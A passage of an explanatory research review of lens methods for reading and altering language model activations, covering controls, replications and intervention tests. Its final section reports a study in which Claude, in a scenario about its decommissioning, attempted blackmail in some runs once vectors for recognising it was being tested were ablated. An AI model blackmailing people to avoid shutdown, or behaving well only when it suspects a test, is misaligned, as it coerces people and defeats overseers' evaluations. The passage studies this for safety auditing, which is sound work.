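or 0 if r is larger than K. The area is the average contribution over all the concepts. With K = 100, rank 1 contributes 1, rank 3 contributes 0.76, rank 10 contributes 0.5 and rank 100 contributes 0. Moving a concept from 100th to 10th place is worth as much as moving it from 10th to 1st, which suits a readout whose users look only at the top of the list.

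A single prompt is weak evidence, whether or not "spider" ranks highly in the lens's output. If it doesn't, the model might have memorized that web-spinners have eight legs and answered without using "spider", in which case the lens's output would be accurate. If it does, the only reason might be that the prompt contains "webs". A useful test needs many prompts and some control for word association.

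### Three lenses on six kinds of prompt

Anthropic's researchers compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts: two-step facts, associations, multilingual questions, arithmetic that depends on the order of operations, rhyming poetry, and text with typos. Every intermediate concept was a single token. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step facts and associations, but substantial on the other four sets.

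The tuned lens did worse than both, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the researchers read the activation at a full stop or a line break, where the next token carries little information, so a lens that mainly predicts the next token reveals nothing useful.

The lenses fail differently on individual prompts. In one two-step question, the model had to identify Mars to answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in that order at successively later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the first 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through, with "Mars" lower at some layers. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the failures, so the scores on the full sets are better evidence of how common such failures are.

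Arithmetic allows a stricter check, because the intermediate values have to appear in a particular order. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. In the J-lens, 21 reached the top rank about 71% of the way through the model, 42 reached it about 8 percentage points later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. If the lens merely associated these numbers with the expression, we would not expect them to appear in the right order.

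### Predicting the next token is a different task

The same researchers also measured how well each lens matched the model's own next-token probabilities. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens was the worst of the three, behind even the logit lens through most of the network.

The two tests favour different readouts. Halfway through the spider prompt, a lens that predicts the output should rank "8" first and "spider" low, since the model isn't about to say "spider". A lens that describes the current contents should rank "spider" first and "8" low. The J-lens is also built mostly from effects on later tokens, and it omits the constant term that would help with prediction. Poor prediction isn't evidence for the J-lens, though, because a lens made of random numbers would also predict badly. The evidence has to come from how well it recovers intermediate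 concepts.

This affects how to interpret an apparent failure to replicate the J-lens. A self-described beginner compared it with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million), mainly by how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 held-out prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small model and 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference on the small model. But Anthropic's J-lens also did worse on this kind of score, so the result agrees with the original paper.

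The GPT-2 test also scored predictions of the next five tokens, and the logit lens again did better. This result counts more against the J-lens, which is supposed to capture effects on future tokens. But the J-lens describes average effects, while the next five tokens of a particular text depend on everything else in that text. Neither score measures whether a lens can detect a concept that the model uses but doesn't output. To test that on GPT-2, someone would first have to find enough two-step questions that such a small model can answer.

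### Which layers a lens can read

On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lenses behaved differently at different depths:

| Share of the model's depth | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Noise | Noise | Guesses that come from its fixed bias |
| About 38–58% | Intermediate concepts begin to appear | Mostly noise | Likely output |
| About 62–92% | Intermediate concepts | Many of the same concepts | Likely output |
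| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

Anthropic's researchers located the boundaries with several measurements, including how sharply the J-lens scores peak on a few words and how often the same top word persists across neighbouring positions, compared with shuffled ones. Both measurements rise a little over a third of the way through the model and fall near the end, where the top words suddenly start to match the next token.

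These measurements all use the J-lens, so they can't show whether the early layers lack concepts the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them. The researchers also ran a test that didn't depend on the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' token vectors and varied the proportions. At each layer, they measured where the blend's activation lay between the activations for each country's name alone.

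In early layers, the activation moved smoothly as the blend changed. From about 38% of depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Something in the model changes near the depth where the J-lens becomes readable. But the test doesn't rule out that earlier layers contain concepts the model could express, and the researchers leave that question open.

Some evidence suggests that the lens is at fault. In early layers, the J-lens vectors for different words occupy relatively few dimensions, which makes the words harder to tell apart. Wang and Reid's looped model provides clearer evidence, since lenses with nearer targets found "Italy" in loops where the standard lens showed only punctuation. But the J-lens can read some content in Claude's early layers. In the blending experiment, it ranked an unblended country name highly after only a few layers, although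 the country was part of the input, so the model didn't have to infer it.

Researchers could test this by training probes for known intermediate concepts on the early layers, or by aiming a J-lens at a nearer layer. If either finds "spider" where the standard lens doesn't, the problem is the lens. Without such a test, a word missing from the lens's output in the first third of a model is no evidence that the concept is absent. Researchers also need to measure the boundaries again for each model, since these percentages come from Claude.

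### Replications on other models

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the J-lens work at Anthropic's request. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026) includes a replication that Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia ran on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They built the lens from 25 sequences of 128 tokens each and wrote new prompts suited to the model.

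They scored each set by the harmonic mean of the concept's rank, which gives most weight to the best ranks. For comparison, they applied the logit lens to the same concepts and tested the final answer and the Chinese word for the concept. They examined both the readouts and the effects of altering the activation.

| Prompt set | J-lens lead over the logit lens on Claude | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
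| Two-step facts | Small | Weak, and confounded with the answer |
| Associations | Small | Low scores, but related words ranked well |
| Multilingual | Substantial | Replicated |
| Order of operations | Substantial | Did not replicate |
| Poetry | Substantial | Did not replicate |
| Typos | Substantial | Replicated |

Nanda counts associations as a success because the scoring accepted only one word per prompt, and related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones. This interpretation is reasonable, but it relies on looking at examples after the scores were known. For poetry and arithmetic, Nanda suggests that experimenter error or a weaker model may explain the failure.

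The problem with two-step facts is more general. When the team swapped countries inside the model, swapping the answers worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as "France" and "Paris" have closely related directions. If so, "France" could appear in a readout because the model has already reached "Paris". A good test needs intermediate concepts that don't closely resemble their answers, such as "spider" for the answer "8".

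Nanda is nevertheless persuaded that models hold intermediate results in a form the J-lens can partly read, and that the J-lens reads them better than the logit lens does. The Qwen results support the first claim more firmly than the second. Two of the six sets clearly replicated. The small number of sequences probably doesn't explain why the others didn't, since ten were enough on Claude. The layer pattern also appeared on Qwen, but less cleanly, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle.

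*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports a near tie in a larger model, DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The researchers asked it questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" They placed a row of dots between the question and the answer, and looked for the two atomic numbers and their sum in the activations at the dots and nearby tokens.

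They fitted a J-lens on 100 sequences and compared it with the logit lens on 244 questions that the model answered correctly. For each value, they found the layer and position where the top-ranked integer was most often right. Both lenses picked the same place every time:

| Value | Logit lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Second number | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| Sum | 88.5% | 88.1% |

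These best places were at layers 50, 51 and 59 of about 60. On Claude, the two lenses also gave similar readouts that late in the model, so a tie here doesn't rule out the J-lens being better in the middle layers. But Brauer and colleagues report that on DeepSeek the J-lens didn't reveal the numbers any earlier than the other lens did. Its advantage may depend on the model or the task, so running both lenses is a sensible precaution.

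Ranking only integers was important because, on DeepSeek V3, this version of the J-lens raises the scores of all number tokens through the first two-thirds of the network. A test that counted any number in the top ten as a success would have given the lens a higher score for this.

### Known content that the lens misses

The six prompt sets contain only concepts with single-token names. Anthropic's researchers also tested the J-lens on 126 two-step questions whose intermediate concepts had names one to four tokens long. It was good at finding single-token concepts but did much worse as the names got longer. It showed at best "phot" for "photosynthesis", and it showed "black" in the blackmail scenario.

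They also tried a *template lens*, which covers about 12,700 whole words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages and contrasted that average with the averages for other words. This lens did about equally well at every length, and it showed "blackmail" in full. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped to the answer. A few words also ranked near the top on many transcripts where they made no sense, so the researchers deleted them from the vocabulary.

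A more serious gap is that the readout can miss information the model uses routinely. To continue a passage with fixed-width lines, a model must track how many characters each line contains. On 11 such passages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in the right place on nearly every trial, yet numbers almost never appeared in the J-lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers instead asked the model for the line's length, and they appeared at even more positions when the researchers asked for the first letter of the number's name.

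The model needed the count in all three cases, but the lens showed it only when the task involved reporting the count or reasoning with it. Success on two-step questions is therefore weak evidence that a lens will reveal what the model does automatically. If recognising a staged email became automatic, "fake" could be missing from the lens output for the same reason.

### Checking for empty successes

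A lens can also score well without reading the model's intermediate results. The simplest control is a matched prompt that doesn't call for the concept. If the spider question is changed to ask about "the animal that builds dams", the score for "spider" should fall and the score for "beaver" should rise. A sentence that mentions webs without asking about the animal would show how much of the "spider" score comes from word association.

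Brauer and colleagues used a version of this check on algebra problems, reading the activations with the logit lens. The correct value of a hidden variable was among the readout's top five numbers for 94.8% of problems, compared with 1.3% when they checked each value against the readout from a different problem. The readout therefore contained information about the particular problem, beyond a general preference for certain numbers.

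The model's own mistakes can also serve as a control. In the addition task, combining the readouts from all the filler positions put the sum among the top two numbers for 21.7% of the questions DeepSeek answered correctly, but for only 2.0% of those it got wrong. Both original numbers were still readable on the questions it got wrong, so word association can't explain why the readout tracked whether the model had managed the addition.

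#### Common words

Some tokens rank highly whatever the activation contains. GPT-2's final normalization adds a fixed vector, which adds a constant to each token's score regardless of the prompt. This constant differs between tokens, and in the GPT-2 test it correlated with the logarithm of the token's frequency in a sample of 300,000 tokens (r = 0.656). Log frequency therefore accounts for about 43% of the variation in the constant.

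Subtracting the constant made both lenses look much worse. At the first layer, the median rank of the model's top token went from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. The logit lens still did better, but much of the apparent accuracy at that layer had come from favouring common tokens.

In one attempt to improve the J-lens, the tester kept only the largest 1% of entries in its matrix. The J-lens then won at 7 of 11 layers, but this result was misleading. Its top choices across all 60 prompts were only nine different tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. A lens can gain a lot by always guessing common tokens, since the ten most common make up about a quarter of the English text that Gupta and colleagues analysed.

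A rare word such as "fictional" gains less from this than a comma does, but researchers can correct for it in the same way, by subtracting the word's average score over many unrelated texts or comparing its score with those of other words of similar frequency. To measure evaluation awareness, Anthropic's researchers took the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the J-lens and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated nouns, such as "recipe" and "guitar".

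Brauer and colleagues found that subtraction can help or hurt. They gave the top tokens from each readout to other language models, which acted as judges and had to guess the hidden numbers. When the filler was dots, subtracting each token's average score across examples raised one judge's success rate from 73.8% to 82.4%. When the filler was a counting sequence, it lowered another judge's success rate from 90.6% to 79.1%, under a more lenient cutoff. Digits were common in every counting example, so subtraction lowered the rank of some digits the judge needed.

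#### The number of places searched

The known-concept test checks for one word at one position, while an auditor may search a whole transcript for anything suspicious. If a lens returned 10 random words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that "fake" appears in a given list would be 10/50,000, or 0.02%.

| Search | Lists | Chance of finding "fake" at least once |
|---|---|---|
| One position, 14 middle layers | 14 | 0.3% |
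| One position, 25 layers | 25 | 0.5% |
| 500 positions, 25 layers | 12,500 | 92% |

Looking for any of 20 related words raises the chance of a random match at one position across 25 layers from 0.5% to about 10%. Real readouts aren't random, and neighbouring layers tend to repeat each other, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they show why researchers should choose the words, layers, positions and cutoff before they look at the readouts. If they find an unexpected pattern, they can write it down and test it on new transcripts. They should also run the same search on control transcripts and report how often it finds a match there.

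#### Random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones and recomputed the heat maps meant to explain its decisions. Some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so those maps couldn't have depended much on what the network had learned.

For a lens, one could keep the token vectors and the unembedding, randomize the layers between them, and rebuild the lens. The randomized layers no longer compute anything useful, so if "spider" still ranks highly, the likely cause is that "webs" and "spider" have similar token vectors. Randomizing only the layers before the readout destroys the intermediate result but keeps the later layers intact. Randomizing only the layers after the readout preserves the intermediate result and tests whether the J-lens depends on what those layers learned.

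A good linear approximation wouldn't make a lens that fails this check trustworthy. Janiak and colleagues found that untrained models behave more linearly than trained ones along the paths they tested, so a Jacobian could approximate an untrained network well even though the network has computed nothing worth reading.

#### Agreement between decoders

Another check is to read the same activation by a different method. Patchscopes, for example, inserts an activation into a separate prompt that is designed to make the model put the activation's content into words. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) compares Patchscopes with the logit lens on whether a model had settled on its final answer partway through its written reasoning. In the middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of reasoning steps.

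The logit lens alone detected the answer in 0.0% of steps, so in nearly all the disagreements only Patchscopes detected it. If Patchscopes is right, the logit lens seems to give few false alarms on this task but to miss the answer often. The tuned lens agreed with the logit lens at least 99.2% of the time, but both use the same unembedding and can make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues looked only for final answers, and two methods may agree on those without agreeing on intermediate concepts.

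Raw agreement can also mislead. If two unrelated methods each return "no" for 90% of cases, they agree on 82% of cases by chance. Researchers need to report how often both methods detect the concept, along with the overall agreement rate.

Anthropic's researchers compared their evaluation-awareness score with natural-language autoencoders, which use one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. The score separated positions the autoencoders had flagged from a sample of unflagged ones with an AUROC of 0.853. Nanda treats this as some corroboration, but expects the two methods to be correlated because both rely on the structure of the model's token vectors.

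The two methods gave conflicting results for a conversation in which Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly replied in Russian to an English message. The autoencoder's output indicated that the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka" appeared. The J-lens showed no Russian-related words at those early positions, and an automated investigator that used it concluded that the model had no such representation. The benchmark counted that conclusion as an error because its scoring treated the autoencoder's reading as correct, but we can't tell from the comparison alone which method was right.

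## Checking a readout by changing the activation

When two decoders disagree, as they did over the Russian reply, a third may not show which is right. Even if Claude did represent the user as Russian before the word "vodka", that information may not have affected the language of its reply. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the information from the activations at those positions and see whether the model still answered in Russian.

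An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows why a readout alone can't answer this kind of question. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages, each in a language the text never named. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages. The language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four tasks.

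The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations for a Spanish passage. The model identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones. These last two results did not depend on the word, although it was readable in the activations during those tasks too.

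This swap covered only the question's tokens, so the model could have continued the passage from information stored at the passage's own tokens. The line-length experiment avoids this problem because the researchers changed the count at every position. When they moved every count in the forties into the sixties, the model reported a line length of 65 instead of 46 but kept breaking its lines in the same place.

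### Three ways to change an activation

Each word in the J-lens has its own vector v, a row of the matrix W_U J. The dot product of v with an activation h is the word's score before normalization. Researchers can also use v to change h.

Take an activation with three numbers, h = (3, 0.5, 2). Let the vector for "spider" be (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "ant" be (0, 1, 0), so that the third number stands for everything else.

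- Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along a vector. Ablating "spider" gives (0, 0.5, 2).
- Steering adds a multiple of a vector. Adding 2 units of "ant" gives (3, 2.5, 2).
- A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts. Swapping "spider" and "ant" gives (0.5, 3, 2).

The formula for a swap is

c = V†h

h_new = h + αV(σ(c) − c)

V is a matrix with the two word vectors as its columns. Multiplying h by V's pseudoinverse, V†, gives c, the amounts of the two vectors that add up to the closest match to h. σ swaps the two amounts, and α sets the strength of the change, which is 1 for an ordinary swap. In the example, c is (3, 0.5) and σ(c) is (0.5, 3). The difference is (−2.5, 2.5), and adding it to the first two numbers of h gives (0.5, 3, 2).

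The pseudoinverse matters because real word vectors overlap. If the vector for "ant" were (0.6, 0.8, 0), the dot products with h would be 3 for "spider" and 2.2 for "ant", but most of the 2.2 would come from the overlap with "spider". The pseudoinverse gives amounts of 2.625 for "spider" and 0.625 for "ant". Exchanging these amounts changes h to (2.2, 2.1, 2), which swaps the two dot products.

A swap allows a more specific prediction than an ablation does. If Claude uses "spider" to work out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, removing "spider" should make "8" less likely, but so would many kinds of damage. Replacing "spider" with "ant" should make Claude answer "6", and it did.

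### Comparing the lenses by their effects

Anthropic's researchers used both kinds of test to compare the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens. They removed each lens's vector for a known intermediate concept and used KL divergence to measure how much the output probabilities changed. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens vector changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others.

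This is weaker evidence than it looks. Ablating a vector removes the part of the activation that lies along it, so ablating one lens's vector may have a larger effect because it removes more. In addition, the J-lens derives its vectors from the slopes of the model's output, so we would expect changes along them to affect the output.

The swaps are more convincing, because the output has to change to a particular answer. J-lens swaps produced that answer substantially more often than swaps with the other two lenses, in all three sizes of Claude. On 50 two-step questions, with the new concept drawn at random from the same category, the J-lens swaps succeeded 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

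A swap could still succeed for the wrong reason if the vector for "spider" contained a little of "8" and the vector for "ant" a little of "6". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model, which suggests that the model used them before it had the answer. Nanda's team found that swapping the answers worked better on Qwen, so this explanation has not been ruled out for that model.

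Arithmetic offers a stricter test, because the same number should have different effects at different steps. The researchers ran swaps on Sonnet 4.5 with the earlier problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. If 63 replaces the intermediate value 42, the answer should be 63 + 7 = 70. If 63 replaces 21, it should be 63 × 2 + 7 = 133. Each swap made the predicted answer the model's most likely output, up from a negligible probability. A vector that only made the model more inclined to say "63" would not produce 70 or 133. Swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition without using the J-lens vectors for those numbers.

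### A small component with a large effect

The tests above use directions from the lens. To see whether those directions have a special role, Anthropic's researchers built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model replied to the prompt "Tell me about [concept]", then subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts.

The researchers divided each vector into a *J-space component* and a remainder. The J-space component is the part that a weighted sum of a few J-lens vectors (here, up to 16), with no negative weights, can reproduce. It accounted for only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

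They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item from the same category, and counted how often the new item appeared among the model's five most likely outputs. A similar experiment used two-step questions, with concept vectors taken from prompts that hinted at the same intermediate concept in different ways. The J-space component, built from 25 J-lens vectors, accounted for about 10 to 15% of the variance.

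| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step question: predicted answer came first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, the researchers clamped the relevant J-lens amounts, meaning they held them at their values from the original run. This removed all of the remainder's effect on naming and most of its effect on two-step questions. The remainder apparently works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept back into the J-space component.

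For the naming results, the researchers rescaled every change to the same size. A component with 6 to 7% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling magnified it nearly four times as much as it magnified the remainder. The 59% and 5% therefore compare the effects of equal-sized changes in two directions, not how much each part contributes at its natural size. Naming is also what the J-lens was designed to detect. The two-step questions better test whether the component matters for reasoning, and on those the remainder had a larger effect of its own before clamping.

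### Steps that are too large or too small

Another experiment applied the same swap to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the answer whether the prompt asks for the capital, the language or the continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, an ordinary swap put the predicted answer first 76 times, and a swap at double strength did so 101 times.

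The success rate depended heavily on the category. Ordinary swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. Swaps failed mostly when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens vector. This is partly because a swap exchanges the amounts of the two concepts, so if those amounts are 0.6 and 0.5, the activation hardly changes.

Raising the strength can compensate, but it also produces stranger activations. In the three-number example, a double-strength swap gives (−2, 5.5, 2), which contains a negative amount of "spider" and is 1.7 times as long as the original. The J-lens averages slopes measured at real activations, and those slopes may not describe the model's response this far from them. But an ordinary swap could stop just short of the boundary of a flat region like those Janiak and colleagues found. In many of the failed trials,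 the predicted answer had already moved up the ranking. Measuring the output at several strengths, as in the step-size test, would show whether it changes steadily or jumps.

The direction may also be slightly wrong. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda argues that such errors matter more when changing an activation than when reading it. Suppose the model uses a direction u, but the lens vector is v = 0.8u + 0.6e, where e is an unrelated direction at right angles to u. Suppose also that an activation contains 3 units of u and none of e.

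- Reading with v gives a score of 2.4 instead of 3, which is still clearly positive.
- Ablating v leaves 1.08 units of u, more than a third of the concept, and introduces −1.44 units of e.
- Subtracting 3.75 units of v removes all of u but leaves −2.25 units of e.

A stronger intervention removes more of the concept but also does more unrelated damage. In Qwen, Nanda's team found a few Chinese tokens, with meanings such as "what does it mean", that appeared in the J-lens on puns, poems and other ambiguous text. Subtracting these tokens' directions made the model recognise the puns and rhymes less often, but ablating them had little effect. Ablation may have left too much of the concept behind. But the team had chosen the largest steering strength at which the model stayed coherent, and Nanda notes that it is hard to rule out that steering broke something.

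A swap can also fail because the direction is bad, even when the model does use the concept. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude answered "Russian". Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven", didn't change the answer, but swapping whole-word vectors for the two names changed it to "German".

### When later layers compensate

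An ablation can have little effect because another part of the model takes over. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues from the same year, which found that some later components are normally dormant but become active when researchers ablate an earlier one. If a component adds 3.0 to a word's score, and a backup adds 2.5 once the component is gone, the score falls by only 0.5, and someone who saw only that drop would badly underestimate the component's usual contribution.

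One check is to repeat the ablation while holding the later components at their original values. If the score falls by 3.0, the backup explains the difference. The clamping experiment similarly blocked later layers from restoring a concept. Ablating a direction across a band of layers also helps, since a concept removed at one layer can reappear at the next.

### When a patch opens a new path

The opposite error is to find an effect that the model's ordinary computation doesn't have. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output equals x, and x reaches it only through the third number, because the first is multiplied by zero and the second is always zero.

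Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in a value from a run on x = 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first and second numbers:

1. The original hidden vector is (1, 0, 1) and the new one is (5, 0, 5).
2. Along the chosen direction, the two differ only because their first numbers differ.
3. The patch spreads that difference evenly over the first two numbers, which gives (3, 2, 1).
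4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The patch changes the output exactly as replacing the signal would, but it leaves the third number unchanged. It uses information from a number that has no effect on the output to activate one that is normally dormant.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of identifying which of two people receives an object. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired output. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A 100% reduction removes the preference, and above 100% the model tends to favour the wrong name.

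| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, so the MLP doesn't normally pass on the information that the learned direction seems to control. Removing the part of the direction that the output weights map to zero also eliminated most of the direction's effect.

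Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They see such effects as facts about how networks distribute information, and they argue that the removal test also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, they apply the test to the third number, which does carry the signal. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that the output weights cancel leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

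That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe the test as a patch along the line that the vector spans, which amounts to scaling the vector back to length 1. The good direction then gives an output of 5 and passes, but the misleading direction also gives 5. Because this network has only one output, removing the ignored part of either direction leaves the same line, (0, 2, 1), so neither version of the test can separate them. The test can separate directions in GPT-2's MLP because it has 768 outputs.

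Wu and colleagues also note that the learned direction changed only 4.2% of answers, and interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. On either view, the learned direction doesn't justify concluding that the MLP normally carries this information.

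### Bigger effects are not always better evidence

In the residual stream, patching one learned direction had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the entire activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. They prove that if researchers divide an activation into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole activation. If one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of about −2. Patching only the first part leaves out this opposing part, which the network normally includes.

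Training can select for directions with exaggerated effects, because the usual objective for distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps rewarding a larger effect. On film reviews in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction just before the output moved the model's answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Inside the network, DAS with the usual objective also found effects at places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect.

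J-lens vectors aren't trained this way, so they avoid that pressure. But a researcher who tries many layers and strengths and reports the combination with the largest effect reintroduces some of it. Patching in the whole activation from a contrasting prompt provides a comparison that doesn't require searching for a direction.

### Running the test

A test of whether a model uses a concept could go as follows:

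1. Write down the layers, the positions and the expected new output before running anything. For "spider" and "ant", the expected output is "6".
2. Patch the whole activation from a matched prompt to see how large the effect of a realistic change is.
3. Remove the concept from prompts where the readout finds it, and insert it into prompts where the readout doesn't.
4. Repeat at strengths from near zero to beyond an ordinary swap, and report the whole curve.
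5. Make changes of the same length along random directions and along directions for unrelated concepts.
6. Run the altered model on other tasks to look for side effects.

Random directions are a weak control, because models barely respond to changes along many of them. A related concept is a stronger control. In one experiment, Claude read a sentence that implied a concept, such as France, and had to name a country that the sentence was *not* about. Removing "France" from the earlier layers in the range where the J-lens is readable made the model wrongly say "France" about five times as often. Removing an equal amount of another concept from the same category caused a much smaller increase. After the same removal of "France", the model could still name the implied country when asked to, so the effect depended on the task.

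Side effects can be large when an intervention covers many concepts. Anthropic's researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to output, and tested the model on fourteen tasks. Scores barely dropped on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a text. At the heaviest setting, scores on two-step questions fell to near zero. Scores on translation, summarization and sonnets fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Scores on maths problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps.

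Nanda raises a further problem with tests on long answers. Removing a word's direction may only stop the model from writing that word, and the rest of the answer depends on what the model has already written. The behaviour could therefore change because the word is missing from the text, even if the model's reasoning still uses the concept. Measuring next-token probabilities before the model has written anything avoids this problem.

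Results from one model may not carry over to another, so a claim about a particular model needs tests on that model. *Steering off Course* (2025) reports that the success of steering varies between models. In the J-lens results, swaps that redirected Claude's choice of item had only a weak effect on Qwen.

The results can fall into several patterns:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| An ordinary swap gives the predicted answer, and controls of equal length don't | The model uses the concept in this computation |
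| Inserting the concept works, but removing it does nothing | The direction can influence the output. The model may not rely on it here, or removal may be incomplete, or a backup may have taken over |
| Removing the concept changes the output, but inserting it does nothing | The model may need the direction along with other information, or the removal may have caused general damage |
| The effect appears only at strengths close to incoherence | Little, unless controls of the same strength have no such effect |
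| Unrelated directions of equal length have the same effect | General disruption |
| A learned direction works, but patching the whole activation doesn't | The patch may have opened a path that the model doesn't normally use |
| No intervention has any effect | The model may not use the concept, or the direction may be wrong |

The number-word swaps fit the last row. None of the 48 worked at ordinary strength. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that it may represent them along directions that the J-lens vectors for number words don't match. Repeating the swaps with directions built from the model's own activations, as in the experiment on concept vectors, would help distinguish these explanations.

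## Deciding what a readout proves about a model's safety

A successful swap shows that a model uses a concept in one computation. Safety claims are usually broader and concern why a model behaved well, what it was trying to do, or how it would act if nobody were testing it. Published audits vary widely in how well they support such claims.

### Recognising a test

The most thorough evidence comes from the blackmail scenario in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" as it read about the decommissioning. The researchers conclude that the model noticed an opportunity for blackmail and considered taking it. The readout is better evidence that the model noticed the opportunity than that it considered taking it, because any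 careful reader of those emails would think of leverage, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 unmodified runs.

"Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens readout early in the same prompt. To test these readouts, the researchers collected 28 tokens related to artificiality, such as "fake", "scenario", "benchmark" and "mock", from the lens's top 20 across six versions of the prompt. They ran each version 30 times with the matching vectors ablated at every position in the layers where the lens is readable, and 30 times without the ablation.

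With the ablation, the share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180, or 7%. If the ablation made no difference, all 13 attempts would fall in the ablated runs about once in 10,000 times, so the ablation very probably changed the behaviour. The calculation treats the runs as independent, which is not quite true of runs that share a prompt.

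It is less clear that the ablation did so by removing the model's awareness of the test. The paper describes no control in which the researchers removed 28 unrelated vectors of similar strength, so the effect could have come from general disruption to the model. Nanda's objection to tests on long answers, in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, also applies here. The ablation may only have kept the model from writing that it was in a test, and banning those words from the output might have had a similar effect.

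The unmodified runs count somewhat against this explanation, as Nanda acknowledges. In 29% of them, or about 52 runs, the model didn't call the scenario a test, and it never attempted blackmail in those runs. If leaving the thought unwritten were enough to produce blackmail 7% of the time, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing no attempts in 52 runs. But runs in which the model doesn't mention a test may differ from the others in other ways. Banning the 28 tokens from the output while leaving the activations alone would check the explanation more directly.

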